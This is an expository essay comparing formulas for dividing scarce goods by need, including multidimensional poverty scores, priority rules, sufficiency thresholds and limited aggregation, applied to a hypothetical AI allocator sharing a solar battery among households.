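Sabina Alkire and the economist James Foster devised a method for turning lists like these into numbers. Alkire, Foster and colleagues explain it in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (2015). The method has these steps:

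1. Choose the indicators, and collect data on all of them for the same people.
2. Set a deprivation cut-off for each indicator. Anyone below it is deprived in that respect.
3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Add up the weights of the indicators in which a person is deprived. The total is the person's deprivation score.
5. Choose a poverty cut-off, *k*. Anyone whose score is at least *k* counts as poor.
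6. Calculate *H*, the share of people who are poor, and *A*, the average score of the poor. Multiply them to get the overall measure, *M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

Here are three invented people and four indicators, with the deprivations in bold:

| Person | Room temperature (cut-off 18 °C) | Meals a day (cut-off 2) | Trips out a week (cut-off 2) | Visitors a week (cut-off 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | **14** | **1** | **0** | 3 |
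| Omar | **15** | 3 | 4 | **0** |
| Joan | 20 | **1** | 5 | 6 |

If each of the four indicators has a weight of 0.25, Ruth scores 0.75, Omar 0.5 and Joan 0.25. With *k* at 0.5, Ruth and Omar count as poor. *H* is therefore 2/3, *A* is 0.625 (the average of 0.75 and 0.5), and *M*₀ is about 0.42. Joan's missing meals don't enter the total, because the method leaves out the deprivations of people who don't count as poor.

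Now suppose that someone decides meals matter more. Raising that weight means lowering the others, since they must still add up to 1:

| Weights | Ruth | Omar | Joan | Who is poor | *H* | *A* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ruth and Omar | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Meals 0.40, others 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Ruth | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Meals 0.50, others 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Ruth and Joan | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

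With a weight of 0.4 on meals, Omar is no longer counted as poor and measured poverty falls by about a third, although his room is as cold as before. With a weight of 0.5, Joan is counted as poor instead of him. An allocator that helped only the poor would switch its help from Omar to Joan because someone chose a different weight.

The choice of *k* matters just as much. Counting people as poor if they have a single deprivation would fit Nussbaum's view that everyone is owed the threshold level of every capability, but Alkire and colleagues warn that this often classifies a very large share of a population as poor. Requiring deprivation in everything measured identifies hardly anyone as poor.

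Some features of the method suit an allocator. Because each indicator has its own cut-off, Omar's three meals a day can't cancel out his cold room, as they might in an ordinary average. The indicators can also measure results, such as the temperature of a room, so they can detect a draughty house even if its owner buys plenty of electricity. But they usually record functionings, which are easier to observe than capabilities. If Joan eats once a day because she is fasting, an allocator could wrongly conclude that she can't get enough food.

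A more serious problem is that the basic score measures how many deprivations someone has, but not how deep each one is. Household A, with a comfortable home and failing lungs, might be deprived in only one of four or five indicators. With equal weights and *k* at 0.5, A would not count as poor. The remedy is to give any indicator that involves a danger to life a weight of at least *k*, so that a deprivation in it is enough to count a household as poor. Alkire and colleagues also describe versions of the measure that use the size of each shortfall when the data allow it.

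*M*₀ would also be a poor target for an allocator to minimise. Suppose the allocator has one heater to give away, and the weights are equal. If it warms Ruth's room, her score falls to 0.5, she still counts as poor, and *M*₀ falls from 0.42 to 0.33. If it warms Omar's room, his score falls below *k*, his remaining deprivation is no longer counted, and *M*₀ falls from 0.42 to 0.25. By this measure, the heater does twice as much good for Omar, even though he was better off than Ruth to begin with.

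The method's designers built it to measure poverty across populations, and it is widely used for that. *Acute Multidimensional Poverty* (Alkire and Santos, 2010) applied it to 104 developing countries, using ten indicators of health, education and living standards. The method remains the basis of an index that Oxford researchers and the United Nations publish every year, according to the documentation for mpindex, a free program that does the calculation. An allocator would mainly use the individual scores, and could use *H* and *A* to check how the whole group is doing.

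### Capabilities in work on AI

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) called on machine learning researchers to express Sen's idea of equality of capability in mathematical terms, while noting that it can require a great deal of information. This is a drawback, because an allocator has to ask about people's bodies, homes and families to learn their conversion factors. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) pointed out that anyone who describes unfairness as a problem of "resource allocation" has already chosen to measure resources, a choice that capability theorists think is biased against disabled people.

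*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) builds an ethical framework on Nussbaum's version of the capability approach. It interprets her list as open to additions but not to removals, which would violate human dignity. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) also relies mainly on her version, and stresses that people must be free to leave a capability unused.

*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) comes closer to a working system. It proposes simulating homeless people in Barcelona and the services around them, to compare policies before anyone tries them. It translates Sen's terms into a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent in some state chooses an action, moves to a new state with some probability, and receives a reward. A person's resources and characteristics make up the state, and conversion factors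 set the probabilities. Capabilities are the actions open to the person, and the rewards reflect the person's needs and values.

Their paper works through one small example, in which two sick people both want to be healthy. One is registered with the city and can see a doctor, which brings a reward of +10 and better health. The other is not registered, so the law rules out seeing a doctor, and the only remaining action brings a reward of −10 and worse health. A model of what people want would treat the two as identical, whereas this model shows that the law has taken an option away from one of them. But the example tests very little, because the researchers chose the rewards and set every probability to 1, so the outcome follows from their assumptions. The paper reports no simulation results.

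For the full model, Aguilera and colleagues intend to use what homeless people have told interviewers about their priorities. In the sources they cite, bodily health ranks equally with affiliation and control over one's environment, while life itself ranks lower, in the same group as play. These answers are evidence against assuming that survival always comes first. They may also partly reflect adaptive preferences, if people who have slept outside for years have stopped expecting to live long.

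## Formulas for dividing a scarce good among people in need

On the battery's second day, A, B and C all have serious needs, and 15 kWh isn't enough to meet them all. The allocator can use a list of needs or capabilities to establish that all three have a claim, but not to decide how many kilowatt-hours each should get. Philosophers have proposed several rules of division, which are easiest to compare when applied to the same problem.

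The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses food as an example. Suppose that Maya and Leo each need 2,000 kilocalories (kcal) a day, but Maya has 1,000 and Leo has 1,500. Maya's shortfall, the gap between what she has and what she needs, is 1,000 kcal, and Leo's is 500. The allocator has 600 kcal to divide between them.

### Proportional shares and equal gaps

The most obvious rule divides the good in proportion to people's shortfalls. Each person's share is the stock multiplied by their shortfall and divided by the total shortfall. Maya gets 600 × 1,000 ÷ 1,500 = 400 kcal and Leo gets 200, which leaves her 600 short and him 300 short.

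People often divide rewards this way, so that someone who did twice the work gets twice the pay. It suits needs less well, because Maya started out twice as far short as Leo and still is after the division. The same would happen with any stock too small to feed them both.

The allocator could instead leave everyone with the same shortfall. It subtracts the stock from the total shortfall and divides the result by the number of people: (1,500 − 600) ÷ 2 = 450. Maya gets 550 kcal, Leo gets 50, and each is still 450 short. Miller reports that people often prefer this solution when researchers ask them to divide health care.

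The usual objection is that gaps can also become equal when someone loses and nobody gains. If two patients need the same operation and the hospital can treat only one, following the rule may mean treating neither. According to Hassoun (2009), in *Meeting Need*, Miller once gave the rule a qualified defence, suggesting that in a fuel shortage it might be acceptable to throw some fuel away rather than let a few people have more than the rest. That is hard to accept if the fuel would have kept somebody warm.

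Hassoun found another problem in a formula by Miller that, on her reading, adds the differences in unmet need between every pair of people to the total unmet need. Suppose one person is two units short, five people are one unit short, and one person has enough. The allocator can give one unit to the worst-off person or one unit to each of the five. Miller's formula favours the worst-off person, but if four more people who already have enough join the list, it favours the five. An allocator using it to distribute food could therefore change who receives some because people who needed none had registered.

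### The smallest total and the largest gap

Another rule is to minimise the sum of everyone's remaining shortfalls. This doesn't settle how to divide the food between Maya and Leo, because every division that wastes nothing leaves a total of 900 kcal unmet. The rule favours some people over others only when they benefit more from the same amount of the good, so it favours whoever is easiest to help. Miller argues that if it is unjust to leave a need unmet when the means to meet it are at hand, then it is plausible that we should minimise the total injustice of this kind. He still rejects the rule, because following it can mean doing nothing for the people in greatest need.

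Under strict priority, the allocator gives to the person with the largest gap until they draw level with the next person, and then helps both equally. Maya gets the first 500 kcal, and she and the other person split the last 100, so they again receive 550 and 50. But this rule never wastes anything for the sake of equality, so if only one of two patients can have the operation, one of them still gets it.

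The objection to strict priority is that it ignores how much other people must go without to help the neediest. If a whole day's food would improve Maya's condition only slightly, she still gets it all, however many other people it could have fed.

### Weighted priority

The philosopher Roger Crisp defends a compromise. The allocator multiplies each person's gain by a weight that reflects how needy they were at the start, adds up the results and picks the division with the highest score. If the weight is the initial shortfall, every kilocalorie counts for 1,000 when it goes to Maya and 500 when it goes to Leo:

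| Maya's share | Leo's share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 400 × 1,000 + 200 × 500 = 500,000 |
| 550 | 50 | 550 × 1,000 + 50 × 500 = 575,000 |
| 600 | 0 | 600 × 1,000 = 600,000 |

So Maya gets everything. She ends up 400 kcal short while Leo is 500 short, which means that a rule meant to favour the worse-off has favoured her past the point where she was worse off. (The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates these weights by treating 200 kcal for the needier person as equivalent to 100 for the other. That is the wrong way round: 50 kcal for Maya counts as much as 100 for Leo.)

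Letting the weights fall as each person's gap closes fixes this problem. In Hassoun's version, Maya's first kilocalorie would count for 1,000, her second for 999, and so on. Once her gap has shrunk to 500, she and Leo count equally, so Maya ends up with 550 kilocalories and Leo with 50.

Falling weights don't stop many small gains from outweighing a large one. Suppose a kidney transplant lowers a patient's need score from 100 to 0, and a painkiller for a headache lowers someone's score from 1 to 0. With fixed weights, the transplant counts for 10,000 and each cured headache for 1, so curing 10,001 headaches outweighs the transplant. To prevent this, Crisp proposes setting a threshold and considering needs below it only if something is left over. He admits that the allocation then depends entirely on where the threshold is.

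### Counting the people helped

Hassoun has the opposite worry, that weights can favor one person at the expense of too many others. If one person is 100 units short and everyone else is one unit short, giving the first person one unit counts for more than fully meeting the needs of 99 others. Under the effectiveness principle, the allocator therefore ranks the possible policies twice, by how much weighted need they relieve and by how many people they help, and combines the two rankings.

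If the weights fall as needs are met, giving Maya 550 and Leo 50 scores about 423,000, compared with 420,000 for giving Maya everything and 400,000 for proportional shares. This split ranks first by score and ties with proportional shares for first by number of people helped.

The principle has practical faults. A ranking shows which policy is better but not by how much, so a tiny advantage in weighted need can cancel a huge difference in the number of people helped. It is also unclear what counts as help. If a single kilocalorie does, an allocator can give Maya 599 kilocalories and Leo 1 and claim to have helped them both. Miller adds that counting the people helped makes the headache problem worse, and doubts that getting nothing means a person has been disrespected if their claim was properly considered.

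Miller finds more promise in counting the people whose needs are met in full. That would favour giving Leo 500 kcal and Maya the remaining 100. *Needs as reference points* (Weiss, Bauer and Traub, 2017) offers some evidence that people think this way. In its experiments, ratings of a distribution's justice jumped when someone reached the threshold of having enough. Miller is puzzled about why they should. If he owed one person £200 and another £400, and had only £200, which he couldn't split, he can't see why justice would require him to pay off the smaller debt.

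Hassoun tested the effectiveness principle by asking 33 people to rank four ways of sharing vitamins among four people with different deficiencies. The most common ranking, given by 12 participants, put a version of strict priority first and equal shares second. Hassoun concedes that this looks like support for strict priority, but argues that the results also fit the effectiveness principle, because 23 of 31 participants preferred the strict-priority option to one that the principle rules out. Hassoun calculates that only a quarter would have done so by chance, but the correct figure is half, since either option is equally likely to come out ahead in a random ranking. The result still looks like more than chance, but it is weak support for a principle whose weights are left unspecified.

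### Siebel's combined measure

Hassoun's principle gives no credit for equality. Siebel (2017), in *To Each According to His Needs*, offers a measure that combines full satisfaction of needs with equal satisfaction:

*J* = −[*α* × *F* + (1 − *α*) × *E*]

Each person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the ratio of what they have to what they need. *F* is the average distance from full satisfaction, ignoring anyone who has enough, and *E* is the average distance from the level at which everyone would be equally satisfied. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and Siebel uses 0.5. A perfectly just distribution scores 0, and all others score below 0.

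Giving Maya 550 kcal and Leo 50 scores best, at −0.127, because it leaves them equally satisfied, each with 1,550 of the 2,000 kcal they need. Giving Maya everything scores −0.144, and proportional shares score −0.178.

But Siebel divides by the whole need, not the shortfall, and this can change the answer. Suppose a toddler needs 1,000 kcal and a baby needs 500, and neither has eaten. Their shortfalls are the same as Maya's and Leo's. Under Siebel's measure, the toddler should now get 400 kcal and the baby 200, which meets 40% of each child's need. The distinction seems sensible, since 500 kcal is a quarter of Leo's daily food and all of the baby's.

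The measure gives a stranger result when one person can't be helped. Siebel considers two people who need 10 units each, one of whom is stuck at 5. At *α* = 0.5, raising the other from 5 units to 10 doesn't change the score, because the gain in satisfaction exactly cancels the loss in equality. For any two people with the same need, neither of whom has more than enough, the score at this *α* depends only on the worse-off person. Siebel counts this as an advantage, but an allocator following the measure would have no reason to give the second person five units that would otherwise go to waste. A higher *α* would fix that, though Miller doubts that one value can be right in every context.

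Later measures also account for whether a shortfall was avoidable. *On the measurement of need-based justice* argues that how unjust a shortfall is can depend on whether anyone could have reduced it. Bauer and Siebel (2024), in *Measuring Need-Based Justice*, include measures that count resources spent on people who already have enough. It is worse for B's room to be cold while E heats a hot tub than for it to be cold because the battery is flat.

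### Greatest need or greatest benefit

So far Maya and Leo have had the same capacity to benefit, meaning each kilocalorie closes either person's gap by the same amount. Now suppose an illness lets Maya absorb only a quarter of any extra food. Closing her gap would then take 4,000 kcal.

| Rule | Food given, equal capacity (Maya / Leo) | Food given, Maya absorbs a quarter | Gaps left in the second case |
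|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 | 900 / 300 |
| Equal gaps | 550 / 50 | 600 / 0 | 850 / 500 |
| Least total shortfall | Any division without waste | 100 / 500 | 975 / 0 |
| Strict priority | 550 / 50 | 600 / 0 | 850 / 500 |
| Weighted priority, fixed weights | 600 / 0 | 100 / 500 | 975 / 0 |
| Weighted priority, falling weights | 550 / 50 | 329 / 271 | 918 / 229 |
| Effectiveness principle, falling weights | 550 / 50 | 329 / 271 | 918 / 229 |
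| Siebel's measure, *α* = 0.5 | 550 / 50 | 600 / 0 | 850 / 500 |

When capacities are equal, five of the eight rows give the same answer. When capacities differ, some rules favour the person in greatest need and others favour the greatest benefit. Strict priority gives all the food to Maya and closes 150 kcal of her gap. Minimising the total gap closes 525 kcal, nearly all of it Leo's.

Proportional shares stay the same however much of her food Maya absorbs, because the formula doesn't include capacity to benefit. With fixed weights, the shares change too abruptly. Maya gets everything if she absorbs more than half of her food and only Leo's leftovers if she absorbs less, so a small error in a medical estimate could take away most of her meal. Falling weights avoid this jump, which makes them safer for an allocator working from uncertain predictions.

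"Greatest benefit" is also ambiguous. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) points out that giving priority to whoever has the largest predicted improvement can differ from the efficient choice. Suppose ten doses could improve one patient by 60 points, or five patients by 20 points each. Treating the one patient who improves most gains 60 points, but treating the five is more efficient because it gains 100.

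Ordinary people don't consistently take either side. According to Miller, they consider how needy someone is, both in absolute terms and compared with others, and how much it would cost to help, and they sometimes pass over the neediest person if the cost is high.

### The battery's second day

With 15 kWh to divide, proportional shares meet 71% of each request:

| Household | Request | Proportional shares | Equal gaps |
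|---|---|---|---|
| A (oxygen) | 8 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| B (newborn's heating) | 12 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| C (insulin) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Equalising the gaps would leave A, B and C each 2 kWh short, but C asked for only 1 kWh. C therefore gets nothing, A and B are each 2.5 kWh short, and the insulin may spoil during a day without refrigeration. Under either rule, A's oxygen concentrator stops after about 17 hours, which could kill A even though the arithmetic is correct.

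But kilowatt-hours don't measure harm. Insulin is important, yet C's request is the smallest because refrigerators are efficient. Some needs are also met either fully or not at all. A slightly cooler room may still be safe for a baby, but someone who can't breathe without oxygen needs it for all 24 hours. Spreading the shortage evenly seems fair with food, but it can leave two needs unmet when concentrating the shortage on one would have met the other.

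An allocator should therefore estimate harm before it divides anything. Suppose that without power, A's harm is 100, B's is 80 and C's is 30. A's falls to 0 only with the full 8 kWh, and C's only with the full 1 kWh, while B's falls evenly as the room gets warmer. Minimising total harm gives A and C all they asked for and B the remaining 6 kWh, which reduces B's harm to 40. Strict priority also gives A 8 kWh, but it gives the remaining 7 to B because B's harm, even at 33, is still above C's 30. B's room is then slightly warmer than under the first rule, but C loses the insulin.

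Measuring harm saves A under both rules, but the rules still give different results for C. Minimising the total seems better here, because one kilowatt-hour does much more for C than for B. Setting the scores is the hardest part, because they have to compare different kinds of need. Bauer (2018), in *Sated but Thirsty*, criticises measures of need-based justice for considering only one dimension of need at a time. A summary of survey experiments on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people rank kinds of need, with survival first, then decency, belonging and autonomy. That ranking wouldn't help to choose between oxygen and a newborn's warmth, because both are matters of survival.

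### What a bigger stock changes

*Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems* (Singh, Kanich and Kash, 2026, FAccT) shows that whether these conflicts ease as the stock grows depends on how the allocator measures benefit.

In one example, the first of two groups benefits twice as much from each unit as the second. Under "need-based utility", a group's benefit is proportional to the resources it receives: 2*r* for the first group and *r* for the second, where *r* is the number of units the group receives. The efficient allocation gives everything to the first group. With 2 units, the groups' benefits are 4 and 0, and with 10 units they are 20 and 0. The fair allocation gives both groups the same benefit, so the difference between the two allocations grows as resources increase.

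Outcome-based utility measures the result that the resources produce, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. A second street sweeper halves the time between cleanings, but a third cuts it by only a third. The formulas become 1 − 1/(2*r*) and 1 − 1/*r*. The efficient allocation now gives something to both groups. Adding resources brings efficiency and fairness closer together, as the difference between the groups' benefits shrinks from 0.25 with 2 units to 0.05 with 10.

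Singh and colleagues stress that neither model is right for every good, but their need-based model leaves out the fact that needs can be fully met. Leo, for example, needs only 500 kcal. When Maya absorbs a quarter of her food, the most efficient division relieves more total need than strict priority does. The gap grows to 375 kcal as the stock rises from 0 to 500 kcal, stays there until the stock reaches 2,000, and then shrinks to zero at 4,500, when both have enough. A modest increase in a very small stock can therefore worsen the conflict between efficiency and fairness, while a large enough increase ends it.

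Reporting unfairness only as a ratio can hide improvements. Suppose new street sweepers cut the time between cleanings from 2 days to 6 hours in one region and from 1 day to 3 hours in another. The difference falls from 24 hours to 3, but the ratio is still two to one, so a city that tracked only the ratio would conclude that the new sweepers had done nothing for fairness. Singh and colleagues advise against combining ratios with measures of cost for this reason. To check their results on real data, they simulated restaurant inspections in Chicago with between 2 and 35 inspectors. As the number of inspectors grew, the efficient and fair schedules became more similar on most measures, but hardly at all when the researchers measured unfairness as the ratio of delays between regions.

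*Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (2025) studies how to divide a stock that refills over time, held in a store with limited capacity and random deliveries. It compares giving everyone the same amount with giving slightly more or less depending on how full the store is. Allowing a little inequality between people served at different times greatly reduces inefficiency, and the improvement grows with the size of the store. For households sharing a solar battery, this would justify slightly larger shares on sunny days.

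### Could one formula be enough?

Miller concludes that no single formula captures what people mean by distribution according to need, although he thinks weighted priority comes closer than strict priority. *Measuring needs for priority setting in healthcare planning and policy*, however, proposes a single weighted indicator for a population's health needs.

A fair test of Miller's conclusion is the most flexible simple formula available, which raises each person's remaining gap to some power *p*, adds up the results, and chooses the division with the smallest total. When *p* is 1, the formula minimizes total shortfall. When *p* is 2, it gives weighted priority with falling weights, and as *p* grows, it approaches strict priority. If Maya absorbs a quarter of her food, she gets 100 of the 600 available when *p* is 1, 329 when it is 2, 533 when it is 3, and all 600 when it is 4 or more. One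 formula covers the whole range from greatest benefit to greatest need, and an institution could set *p* in advance and publish it.

The formula has other faults. It favours bringing people up to the threshold, as the participants in Weiss and colleagues' experiments did, only if *p* is below 1. With *p* at 0.5 and equal capacities, Leo gets his full 500 kcal and Maya gets 100. But any value below 1 stops favouring the worse-off, so no single value can achieve both aims. The formula also treats people in the same condition differently. If two people are both 500 kcal short and one absorbs only half of the food, dividing 600 kcal with *p* at 2 leaves that person 360 short and the other 180. The formula also has no term for how the shortfall arose, although Miller reports that people facing scarcity give less to those who caused their own need.

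An engineer could add a term for each of these, but would then have to decide how much each term should count, which Miller thinks varies with the context. So he seems to be right about popular opinion. He doesn't claim that an institution must follow it in every detail, though, and suggests that people may value the threshold only because it is easy to notice. An allocator that hands out food could reasonably leave the threshold out and set *p* at 2. For oxygen it would have to include the threshold, because a patient who gets 17 hours of oxygen may be no better off than one who gets none.

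## How far a need should outrank wants

A formula that divides food by shortfall can also be applied to numbers for how much each household enjoys a hot tub, so any reason to favor needs over wants has to come from outside the formula. In the fruit-sharing experiment in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's *On Dividing Justly* (1984), people divided the fruit differently when health was at stake than when taste was, which suggests that they see such a reason.

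### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they can't trade afterwards. In the health version, doctors have found that Jones gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both care only about the vitamin, and the more the better. In the taste version, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The two have similar incomes, so the prices don't simply show who is richer. The researchers asked 163 people about the vitamins and 122 others about the tastes, and offered them the same five divisions:

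| Jones gets | Smith gets | Benefit to Jones / Smith | Chose it for vitamins | Chose it for tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 8% | 24% |
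| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 2% | 35% |

The answers moved further apart when the researchers made Smith harder to satisfy. Most people gave him extra fruit to make up for a weak metabolism, but few gave him as much when he simply liked the fruit less. If Smith's body extracts only 20 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, he needs 8 of the grapefruit and all the avocados to get as much as Jones. In a new group of 146 people, 82% chose that division. When Smith would instead pay only $0.20 a pound, just 6% of 102 people chose it, and 47% gave Jones every grapefruit.

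So people apply a different rule to needs than to tastes. We can't tell from these answers how far they would rank a need above a taste, because neither version sets Jones's need for vitamins against Smith's pleasure. Most of the respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of an entrance exam. Some may have treated it as an arithmetic problem with a right answer, although lecture audiences in a more relaxed setting answered in much the same way.

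People don't always choose an equal result when something is called a need, either. In another question, Smith needed only a vitamin found in avocados, while Jones needed a vitamin found in grapefruit, plus a little avocado to absorb it. The possible health outcomes were the same as in the first vitamin question, yet only 37% of 110 people equalised them. Slightly more, 38%, gave Jones all the grapefruit and split the avocados, which gave Jones twice Smith's benefit. Evidence of the need mattered too. When Jones and Smith only held different beliefs about which fruit contained the vitamin, 34% split everything equally, compared with 8% when doctors had measured a real difference.

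### A need without a bottom

Strict priority gives wants only what is left after needs are met. On the battery's first day, A, B and C take a total of 21 kWh, D takes 1 if the rent depends on it, and E gets the remaining 8 for the hot tub. If a thousand households asked for hot tubs instead of one, A, B, C and D would still get the same amounts. Strict priority therefore fits the view that no number of hot tubs could justify cutting off someone's oxygen.

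Strict priority has a drawback when a need can never be fully met. Suppose A owns a second oxygen concentrator and asks for the last 8 kWh to keep it running as a backup, which would lower A's risk of dying that day by one in a million. Colton extended the definition of a need to things that reduce danger, and by that definition A needs the backup. Strict priority therefore leaves E's tub cold, and would leave a thousand tubs cold, to power a backup that A would almost certainly never use.

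The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection under the name "bottomless pits", with dialysis and organ transplants as examples. In *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements*, MacIntosh traces it to Braybrooke, who wanted social policy to meet needs in order of importance but admitted he was unsure how to stop medical needs from using up the budget. Everyone's body eventually wears out, and medicine can postpone death at a rising cost. If staying alive always comes first, people will spend their lives working to prolong one another's, with little left for whatever makes a long life worth having. Unlike a utilitarian, someone who ranks needs strictly can't refuse to pay for one more day of life when the money would do more good elsewhere.

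Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents began to resist at about this point. In a third vitamin question, Smith's body extracted only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. For both to get equal vitamins, Smith had to receive 10 of the 12 grapefruit and all the avocados, which left Jones with 200 milligrams when he could have had 1,200. Only 38% of 52 people chose that division, down from 82%. It was still the most popular answer, but most people now preferred a division that gave Jones more.

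MacIntosh considers several solutions. Life-extending treatment might become cheap, or people who live longer might work longer and pay for it, but nobody can count on that. More pressing needs could come first, as when only women with a family history of breast cancer get a genetic test for it. This fails for old age, because everybody ends up needing the expensive treatment and one person's wish to go on living is no less pressing than another's. Perhaps needs belong to groups, and we should ask what older people as a whole need. They would probably need better food, preventive medicine and a higher minimum income before costly machines. But young and old would still compete for resources, and a patient who will die without a machine can fairly ask why the group's average need should count for more.

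MacIntosh leans towards treating staying alive as one project among others. On this view, people's legitimate needs limit each other, as rights do, and a community should approve only projects that its resources can support together. It may refuse to fund endless life extension without denying that the patient needs it. This seems right but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide which projects to approve.

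Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality offers a way to decide how far a need should outrank wants. As Miller describes it, Dworkin asks what health insurance people would buy if they knew what treatments cost but not what illnesses they would get. They would have to weigh more cover against other uses of the money. The five households could ask the same question before the storm. All of them would presumably pay for an oxygen supply in case they turned out to be household A. Few would give up every comfort for a backup machine that helps once in a million days. People vary in how much they fear a given risk, so Dworkin has to settle for the cover that most would choose.

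### Headaches, transplants and a thousand hot tubs

Weighted priority avoids the bottomless pit, because a one-in-a-million benefit counts for almost nothing even after the allocator multiplies it by a large weight. Its flaw is that, with fixed weights, enough small benefits can outrank a serious need, as 10,001 cured headaches did in the kidney transplant example.

This is surprisingly hard to reproduce with the battery. If a thousand households ask to heat their hot tubs, almost nothing changes, because 30 kWh can heat only two tubs and the other 998 households go without whatever the allocator does. Large numbers matter when a small amount of the good is enough to please each person. So suppose the thousand tubs are already hot, and each household wants only 16 watt-hours to run coloured lights for the evening, or 16 kWh in total. After A, B, C and D get their 22 kWh, the remaining 8 kWh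 can light 500 tubs. Lighting the other 500 would take another 8 kWh from someone in need.

The previous section scored the harm of going without power at 100 for A, 80 for B and 30 for C. Suppose D scores 25, because the rent is at stake. If the allocator weights each reduction in harm by the household's starting score, the 8 kWh should come from B, because heating prevents the least weighted harm per kilowatt-hour. Losing it leaves B with about 53 points of harm, or about 4,270 after weighting. If going without a hot tub scores 2, then 500 hot tubs count for 500 × 2 × 2 = 2,000, and the newborn stays warm. Raising that score by one point on the hundred-point scale, to 3, brings the total to 4,500, and the allocator turns down B's heating to power the tubs.

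A score of 3 for a dark hot tub can fairly be called absurd. At 0.1, over 400,000 tubs would be needed to outweigh B's loss, and 8 kWh spread over that many would light none of them. Physical limits therefore protect B. They protect people much less when the allocator hands out money, because it can split money into any number of small benefits, as officials in Oregon found when they ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness. Similarly, the London ring roads that outraged Wiggins offered a vast number of drivers a saving of a few minutes each.

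Some philosophers accept that enough small benefits can outweigh one person's grave loss. Alastair Norcross has argued that societies already trade lives for convenience, since a lower speed limit would save lives but nearly everyone prefers to arrive sooner. If that is permissible, he sees no principled reason to deny that enough headaches could outweigh a life. His example is a strong one against strict priority, but drivers differ from A in an important way, because each driver runs a small risk and gets faster travel, while A would bear the whole loss and get no coloured lights.

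### Drawing a line at enough

Harry Frankfurt, whose test for needs depended on whether a person controls the underlying desire, argued in 1987 that what matters is that everyone has enough, and that equality has no moral importance in itself. Philosophers call this kind of view sufficientarian. Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of medicine to live, and a supply of forty. If all ten get equal shares of four units, they all die, but giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

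Crisp, whose threshold kept headaches from outweighing a transplant, turned this view into rules an allocator could follow. People below the threshold have absolute priority over people above it, and weighted priority applies among those below. Trivial benefits get no priority, even when they go to someone below the threshold. Weiss and colleagues read Crisp as allowing the allocator to aim for the greatest total benefit among people above the threshold.

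Under Crisp's rule, A, B and C get their 21 kWh whether there is one hot tub or a thousand. A doesn't get the backup machine, because one chance in a million is a trivial benefit. The rule therefore prevents a need from taking unlimited resources for trivial benefits, and prevents many small wants from adding up to outweigh a serious need.

If the threshold includes C's 30 points of harm but leaves out D's 25, household D has no more priority than a hot tub. The 1 kWh that would run D's laptop could light 62 tubs instead. Even if a dark tub scores only half a point, 62 of them add up to 31, which outweighs D's 25, so D loses a day's pay and perhaps the flat. If the threshold had included D, even a million tubs couldn't have taken the laptop's power. Lowering the threshold to include D would only move the problem to whichever household just misses the new threshold. Several thresholds would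 do less damage than one. If the allocator served threats to life first, then threats to health or housing, then everything else, a small error in a score would move a household down one step in the order instead of removing all its protection.

### Adding up only comparable claims

Another way to protect A from the hot tubs is to restrict which claims the allocator may add together. Alex Voorhoeve defended a principle of this kind in 2014. He started from the common judgments that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one from death, but should save one person from death before saving any number from a very minor harm. He explained these judgments by proposing that a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. Morality lets people put their own interests first to some extent, but nobody could reasonably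 put avoiding a headache ahead of a stranger's life, so headaches don't count against saving a life.

To use this rule, an allocator needs a definition of "strong enough". Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. Against A's 100, the claims of B, C and D all count, but the claim for an unpowered hot tub doesn't. The first day's allocation is then the same as under strict priority, whether there is one hot tub or a thousand. The two rules differ when many serious needs compete. The 8 kWh that A asks for could refrigerate insulin for eight households like C. Their claims total 240, so they outweigh A's, whereas under strict priority A would win against any number of them. Favoring the eight households seems defensible, though hard on A, because spoiled insulin can also kill people.

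Critics, including Patrick Tomlin, have questioned what the theory implies when new people join the queue. Suppose four households have freezers full of food that will spoil, and each freezer scores 8. Against C alone, a claim counts if it reaches 7.5, so the freezers count, and their total of 32 outweighs C's 30. Then A applies. If the strongest claim in the queue sets the bar for everyone, the bar rises to 25, the freezers no longer count, and C gets the electricity. A's application has changed the outcome between C and the freezers, even if there was always enough power for A.

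The allocator could set a separate bar for each pair of claims, but then its preferences may be circular: enough freezers outweigh the insulin, enough insulin outweighs the oxygen, and the oxygen outweighs any number of freezers. It could also fix the bar in advance. This makes the results predictable, which matters a good deal to people who want to know why their claims lost, but it also turns the bar into a threshold and so brings back D's difficulty.

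Limited aggregation is probably the best account of what most people think about whether relieving many headaches can outweigh saving a life. But a few published thresholds look safer for an AI that has to give consistent answers over time.

### What people do when they have to choose

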